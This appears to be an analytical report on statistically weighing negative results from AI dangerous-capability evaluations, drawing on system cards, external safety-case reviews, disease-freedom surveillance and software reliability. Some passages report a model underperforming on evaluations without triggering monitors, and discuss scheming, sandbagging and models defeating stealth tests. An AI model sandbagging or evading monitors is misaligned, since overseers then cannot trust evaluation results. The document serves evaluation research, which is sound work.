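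RoBMA does better than most alternatives when its estimates can be checked. Bartoš and colleagues compared 15 meta-analyses with large replications whose publication didn't depend on the results. RoBMA overestimated the average effect by 16%, compared with 159% for an ordinary random-effects analysis. Yet in the seven cases where the replication found no significant effect, RoBMA never gave a Bayes factor above 10 in favour of no effect. Its results were inconclusive in six and wrongly favoured an effect in the other. An estimate close to zero isn't enough to show that there is no effect, either. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that RoBMA's prior and its no-effect models both pull the estimate towards zero, even when there is a real effect.

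In *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prefer to calculate the worst-case publication bias when there are only a few studies. An existing formula gives this worst case for a given number of unpublished studies, assuming that larger studies are more likely to be published. If five equally precise studies were published and five were not, the average of the published results could be wrong by up to 0.8 of one study's standard error. That is about 1.8 times the standard error of the average, enough to turn a null result into a significant one. Some common selection models violate the formula's assumption, so Hu and colleagues extend the method.

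These methods have almost no information to use when an AI developer publishes five suites with no successes. There are no borderline results to count, and results that are all zero can't show whether small suites give different answers from large ones. A developer who ran only five suites and one who selected five from ten would publish identical data. A newer version, *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*, allows for results that depend on one another, as suites run on the same model often do, but it can't recover the number of unpublished suites either. Under the worst-case approach, if absence means a success rate of exactly zero, one unpublished suite with a genuine success would refute the claim of absence.

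Knowing which studies exist helps much more. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) uses clinical trial registries, which list trials whether or not their results are published. In simulations, the method removed the bias when the assumed form of selection was correct, but some bias could remain when it was wrong. Making this kind of correction for AI evaluations would require a similar registry.

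### Selection in AI evaluation and the rules against it

The evidence that AI developers could select results without anyone noticing is stronger than the evidence that they do. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one outcome for which the exact numbers of harmful results and trials were both available. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret such a number. An outsider therefore couldn't calculate the Bayes factor for absence, let alone check it for selection, though these gaps don't show that anyone hid a test suite with unfavourable results.

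Researchers can report selectively without acting in bad faith, and studies of the practice have found it to be common. Bartoš and colleagues cite a survey in which about 78% of psychologists had failed to disclose all their outcome measures and about 36% had stopped collecting data after a significant result. Critics argue that the survey overestimated the problem. AI developers have at least as much reason as psychologists to want a particular result, since an unfavourable one may delay a product.

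The strongest commitment to fix thresholds early is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign it must write a framework that defines tiers of risk, explains what risk they will accept, and describes when during development they will run additional, lighter evaluations. They must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model in the EU, and record what they change in it, why and when. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that setting the criteria beforehand stops developers from raising their risk tolerance just before a release decision.

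This limits one of the most tempting choices, but two weeks before release a developer may already have most of its test results, and could write the tiers with those in mind. A risk tier also doesn't determine each test's success rate, scoring rule or tasks, so a developer could keep the tier fixed and still adjust the evidence that the model falls below it.

Kaur proposes an approach closer to that of medical trials. Before a release decision, developers would pre-register the categories of harm, the rates they aim to detect, how they will sample prompts and which results would lead to which decisions. They would then complete a standard form for each negative result. The form includes the unit of counting, the exact counts, the detection rate on a positive control and the smallest effect the test was designed to detect. Developers already have most of this information, so the main drawback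 for them would be losing the freedom to reinterpret results later.

### Good red-teaming is exploratory

One objection to fixing the tests in advance is that nobody can plan a good red-team campaign in full. Skilled testers follow up surprises, drop attacks that lead nowhere and invent new ones. A team that had to follow a list written months earlier might miss the danger it was looking for. Two papers give reasons for more exploration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that the science of evaluating advanced systems isn't fully mature. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of zero for open-ended red teaming because the framework has no procedure for finding new kinds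 of risk before release.

A Bayes factor can be valid even if evaluators didn't choose all the tests in advance, as long as they fix the hypotheses and the weight of each test before they see that test's result. They can choose each test based on everything they have seen so far, because each update to the Bayes factor is based on how probable the new result is under each hypothesis, given the earlier results.

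Suppose a red team has a new attack that brought out the capability in three of ten campaigns against a positive control. The team takes the detection rate as 30% and records, before starting, that a failed campaign will multiply the Bayes factor for absence by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. The campaign fails, the testers notice where the model came closest, and they design a better attack with its own detection rate. This is fine because the team decided how much a failure would count before it saw the result. If the team had waited until the first campaign failed and then claimed a detection rate of 90%, the same failure would have counted as a factor of 10.

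Some exploration is too informal to have a known detection rate. Evaluators can give its failures a Bayes factor of 1, so that they add nothing to the case for absence, and still count any success. A success that others can reproduce shows that the model has the capability, however the testers found it. Reproduction matters because people who search through thousands of outputs will probably find some that only look dangerous. This is harsh on developers who explore a lot and find nothing, but their failures can count as evidence if they measure how well their exploration works on a positive control.

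### What the record should contain

Before each test, evaluators would enter:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the capability, the threshold rate and the success rate allowed under absence
- what counts as one attempt, with the tools, prompts and computing budget
- the scoring rule, and how often it makes each kind of mistake
- the detection rate on a positive control, and the factors that a success and a failure will contribute
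- any prompts, tools or staff shared with earlier tests.

Afterwards, they would add the raw counts for every test, including pilots, crashed runs and abandoned tests, with the reason in each case. If they later decided that a threshold or scoring rule was wrong, they could correct it, but they would date the change and report the result under both versions so that readers could see how much depended on it.

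The entries don't need to be public immediately, since publishing the tasks could help attackers or let developers train models on them. Evaluators could instead file each entry with an outside body, or publish a digital fingerprint that would later prove nobody had altered it. The entries should be numbered in sequence, because a developer could otherwise register ten plans and reveal only the five with favorable results.

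A log won't show tests that a developer ran but didn't enter. An outside auditor could look for these in records of the developer's computer use, although short tests might be hard to distinguish from ordinary research. If the auditor can't rule out unlogged tests, readers should allow for selection in the calculation, as they would with the five published suites.

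## Who weighs negative results this way now, in AI evaluation and elsewhere?

AI developers publish long accounts of their tests, but they usually reach a verdict from the results by counting or by judgement. Specialists in animal health and software engineering, who also have to interpret long runs of negative results, use formulas close to the ones in earlier sections.

### How developers decide that a threshold has not been reached

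OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to giving a rule for combining tests. For biology, the company sets an "indicative threshold" on each test and counts how many the model exceeds. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds for the High level, which concerns meaningfully helping novices create known threats, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. It exceeded none of the four for the Critical level, which includes helping experts develop new threats, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

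The nearest miss on the Critical tests was a score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Two others fell further short, at 0.40 against 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based three of the four partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

To turn "none out of four" into a Bayes factor, OpenAI would need to know the chance that a model with Critical capability would stay below all four thresholds. Suppose such a model has a 30% chance of staying below the threshold on each test, and a model without the capability always stays below. If the tests are independent, the factor for absence is 1 ÷ 0.3^4, or about 123. If a capable model that stays below one threshold always stays below all four, the factor is only about 3.3. OpenAI can't measure these chances directly because there is no model known to have Critical capability in biology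 to use as a positive control.

A count also leaves out two of OpenAI's warnings. The company describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do. It also found that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on evaluations without triggering the monitors. Both problems would make a capable model more likely to produce a clean result, and so would lower the Bayes factor.

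OpenAI is more cautious about refusals. A model that refuses to answer may still be able to answer correctly, so the company counts refusals as successes on the High tests. On one of them, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the threshold of 80%. Evaluators who want to claim that a capability is absent could also count other missing results as successes.

In cybersecurity, the evidence instead suggested that the capability was present. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out Critical capability relied on preliminary evaluations. The company began to act before anyone had demonstrated the capability, which put the burden of proof on showing its absence. The September verdict drew on demonstrations in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks on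 both. The first browser attack worked on a version that lacked some of the normal protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt it to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI was right not to discount confirmed successes because of these failures.

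Anthropic presents its finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold as a judgement based on automated tests and human-run evaluations. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that the newest automated test for the threshold appears to date from May 2026, and asks for new tests, more human-run evaluations and independent assessment.

Anthropic used a different verdict, "inconclusive", for influence campaigns. The version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic discounted the result because the test appeared to be saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to be informative, and because the targets were simulated people. This seems reasonable, because if a harmless model would score just as well, a high score gives a Bayes factor near 1. A low score on such an easy test would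 still have been good evidence that the model lacked the capability.

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds, a critical capability level and an alert threshold that gives earlier warning. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its overall process as a "holistic" assessment that includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. These documents predate the card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to October 2026.

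Under the policy in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company also treats any model it develops before its next regular round of tests as cleared. This is safe only if no new model can go from below the alert threshold to the dangerous level of capability in that time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on a cyber range where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed, which shows how much capability can increase from one model to the next.

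### Audits of published negative claims

Outsiders can rarely turn these verdicts into Bayes factors. Kaur reviewed nine developer documents and found only one outcome reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. Kaur also notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability in those models.

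Kaur audited eight public test suites to see how well they could detect an improvement. If a model produces harmful output 1% of the time and a new version halves that rate, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% with SafetyBench, which has 2,100. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% takes fewer prompts, 299 at the usual 95% confidence. Seven of the eight suites have at least that many, though some of those seven don't measure harmful output at all.

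Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found several widely cited negative results too small to support the policy claims attached to them. They observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't. They also correct for the added risk of error when a developer clears a model of several capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. At a threshold of 1 in 100, each capability would then need 528 failures in a row instead of 299.

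### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The closest published attempt to weigh evaluation results by their likelihoods is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Stephen Barrett and colleagues. The safety case it reviews, from 2025, has two premises. The first is that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on proxy tasks show that it lacks at least one of these.

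Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the case's logic, looked for other routes to harm, weighed the test results and built three counter-arguments. They praised the case as unusually explicit, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or written it only as research.

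The case did not define "severe harm", which is part of the hypothesis, so they took it to mean losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They then found reasons to doubt the first premise. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading company Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. Neither error needed stealth to cause harm. If an AI system could cause harm through a single change that ordinary checks let through, its failures on stealth tests would be no evidence that it couldn't cause harm this way.

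To weigh the test results, two reviewers asked whether each body of evidence was more to be expected if a claim was true than if it was false. They considered whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether that result would carry over to real use. They graded the support on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation":

| Ability | Narrow claim: the model does not reliably show it on these tests | Broad claim: the model lacks it in deployment |
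|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate support | Weak support |

The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the 11 awareness tests measured essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each distinct test gave a Bayes factor of 2 for absence, 11 independent tests would give a combined factor of 2,048, while three would give 8. Of the five stealth tests, only two meaningfully supported the claim of inability, and the reviewers thought two others were weak evidence against it.

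The safety case rests on the model lacking at least one of two abilities. If the model had a 90% chance of lacking each, and the two were unrelated, it would have a 99% chance of lacking at least one. But sandbagging could spoil both sets of tests, and the safety case contains no argument that rules it out. The reviewers also objected that tests of stealth will be useful only for a limited time, because a model with enough stealth would defeat them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a level for tracking stealth and situational awareness, which at least gives the company a place to record changes.

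The reviewers published no likelihoods, partly because of the subjectivity and overlap mentioned earlier. They also argued that precise arithmetic would not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results applied in deployment. The two who did the weighing found it valuable as a discipline but thought its outputs "were not directly useful". The team recommends it to other reviewers only if time permits.

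The objection about subjectivity is weak because a word such as "moderate" rests on the same judgements as a number but is less precise. One reader may take it to mean a factor of 3 and another a factor of 30. The argument about transfer is stronger, but a calculation can include that doubt in the same way as a shared failure. If stealth tests would otherwise give a factor of 20 for absence, a 40% chance that they miss the ability that matters lowers it to about 2.3. These figures are invented, but a reviewer who gave a range for the 40% would show readers how much the conclusion depends on it.

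### METR's judgement of low risk

The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, a view it reached by judgement, without the kind of calculation described here.

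METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Its judgement therefore depends on evidence that the models can't do certain things. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

METR can consistently accept the report's conclusion while finding the argument for it inadequate. The report may have moved the odds only a little, while METR's prior beliefs and other evidence already favoured low risk. The doubt about METR's own methods concerns their detection rate. If a review like this one would produce a finding of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher, that finding gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.6 in favour of low risk.

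After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would have missed this. They also can't test every model themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos and does not plan to release it.

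METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. In a separate review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Software engineers have a formula for evidence from incident-free use. The problem of combining different kinds of test came up first in animal health.

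### How vets show that a country is free of a disease

Countries that export livestock often need to show that a disease is absent. Their two main options were once a statistical analysis of a representative survey and expert judgement about other evidence, such as abattoir checks and farmers' reports. In 2007, Martin, Cameron and Greiner set out a way to analyse all of these sources quantitatively in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*.

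The analyst starts with a design prevalence, the level of infection that the surveillance should be able to detect, such as 1% of herds. The sensitivity of each source is its chance of finding the disease if the disease is present at that level. For a source with several stages, the analyst multiplies the chances at each stage. If a farmer notices the signs half the time, calls a vet in 80% of those cases, and the vet's sample tests positive half the time, the chance of detecting a case is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

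For independent sources with sensitivities Se1, Se2 and so on, the formulas are:

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) × …

probability of freedom = (1 − P) ÷ (1 − P × combined sensitivity),

where P is the probability of infection before the new results. The method treats false positives as impossible, because vets investigate every positive until they have confirmed or dismissed it. The Bayes factor for absence is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − combined sensitivity).

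Suppose blood tests have a sensitivity of 60%, abattoir checks 30% and farmers' reports 20%. Their combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 78%, so if all three are negative, the Bayes factor is about 4.5. An analyst who started with 50% confidence in freedom from infection ends at 82%. The analyst can combine three sources that measure different things because each has a stated chance of missing the same level of infection.

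A second paper, by the same three researchers and two colleagues, applied the method to classical swine fever in Denmark. All 25,332 blood samples that abattoirs collected in 2005 were negative. If 1% of herds had been infected, a single month of testing would have had an 86% chance of detecting it. If 0.1% had been infected, the chance would have been 18%, and reaching a 91% probability that the herds were free of infection took a full year of negative results. The calculation also allowed for infection clustering within herds, much as successes on AI tests cluster within tasks.

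Old results lose value because the disease may have arrived since. If P is the probability of infection after one round of testing and I is the chance of a new introduction before the next, then

probability of infection before the next round = P + I − P × I.

With a 2% chance of introduction per year, the 82% in the example falls to 80% before the next tests, and a second set of negatives raises it to 95%. If the tests are negative every year after that, the probability after testing levels off at about 99.4%. With a 30% chance of introduction, the rate used earlier for a new model version gaining a capability, it would level off at about 88%, no matter how many years of negative results came before.

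AI evaluators could use the same formulas, but they lack most of the inputs:

| Input | Where vets get it | What AI evaluators have |
|---|---|---|
| Design prevalence | International standards or agreements with trading partners | Thresholds in words, seldom with a success rate |
| Sensitivity of each test | Trials on infected animals, field data and expert estimates | Detection rates on positive controls, which developers rarely report |
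| Chance of a new introduction | Records of imports and past outbreaks | No agreed record of how often new versions gain a capability |
| Overlap between sources | Records of which herds each source covers | Partial knowledge of shared prompts, tools and scorers |

The third gap may be the easiest to fill, since developers already test successive versions on many of the same tasks. The second is harder because an AI model, unlike a swine fever virus sampled by a vet, may detect the test and behave differently.

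### What failure-free operation proves about software

Barrett and colleagues doubt that any amount of testing from the outside could support a claim as strong as the DeepMind case needed. They note that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion when severe harm is possible, and that no known method can demonstrate probabilities that low by such testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about conventional software in 1993, in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*.

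Their starting point is a program that has run for a time t without failing. If the assessor has almost no other information about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for a further time s without failing is

t ÷ (t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 1% chance of running another 99,000. An assessor who wanted even odds of a billion failure-free hours would first have to watch the program run that long, about 114,000 years, without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether good development methods, backup versions of the program or experience with similar software could make up for the shortfall in testing, and concluded that they could not.

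This formula gives an AI model with six incident-free weeks in public use only about a 10% chance of going another year without an incident. That is too pessimistic for Opus 4.6, because METR had other reasons for confidence in it, but the formula does show that a few weeks without incidents are weak evidence on their own.

Assessors often do have other information, but find it hard to express as a complete prior over every possible failure rate. A later method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only part of a prior. In a version from Strigini and Povyakalo's 2013 paper, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the assessor states only the probability that the program has no faults. The calculation then spreads the remaining probability over the possible failure rates in whatever way gives the most pessimistic prediction.

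The same reasoning works for failed attempts to bring out a dangerous capability. Let a be the probability, before testing, that the model's success rate is exactly zero. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is at most the largest value, over all success rates q, of

(1 − a) × q × (1 − q)^n ÷ [a + (1 − a) × (1 − q)^n].

The next table applies this to 299 failures. Its last two columns use the corresponding formula for at least one success in a longer series of attempts.

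| Belief in a zero rate before testing | Next attempt succeeds: at most | Any success in the next 299: at most | Any success in the next 2,990: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 270 | 52% | 84% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,080 | 17% | 40% |
| 90% | 1 in 7,600 | 2.6% | 7.3% |

This avoids one of the main difficulties with Bayes factors, because the answer holds for every weighting of the success rates under presence, so nobody has to choose one. It also lets an evaluator allow for an attacker who can make ten times as many attempts. However, the result depends heavily on a, which tests alone can't supply.

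For conventional software, *a* can come from a proof that a short program meets its specification, or from a team's record of writing similar programs without faults. AI evaluators have no equivalent. Nobody can inspect a large model and prove that it can't complete a task, and a rate of exactly zero is hard to defend when answers are partly random. Removing the relevant material from the training data might justify a higher *a*, if evaluators could show how often this eliminates the capability and how often it only hides it.

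They also lack an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. Reliability engineers draw test inputs from this profile so that the system fails at the same rate in testing as in use. A power station's protection system faces a fairly stable range of conditions, but people attacking an AI system choose their inputs, keep those that come closest to working and share them. Their success rate can therefore rise while evaluators still find no failures.
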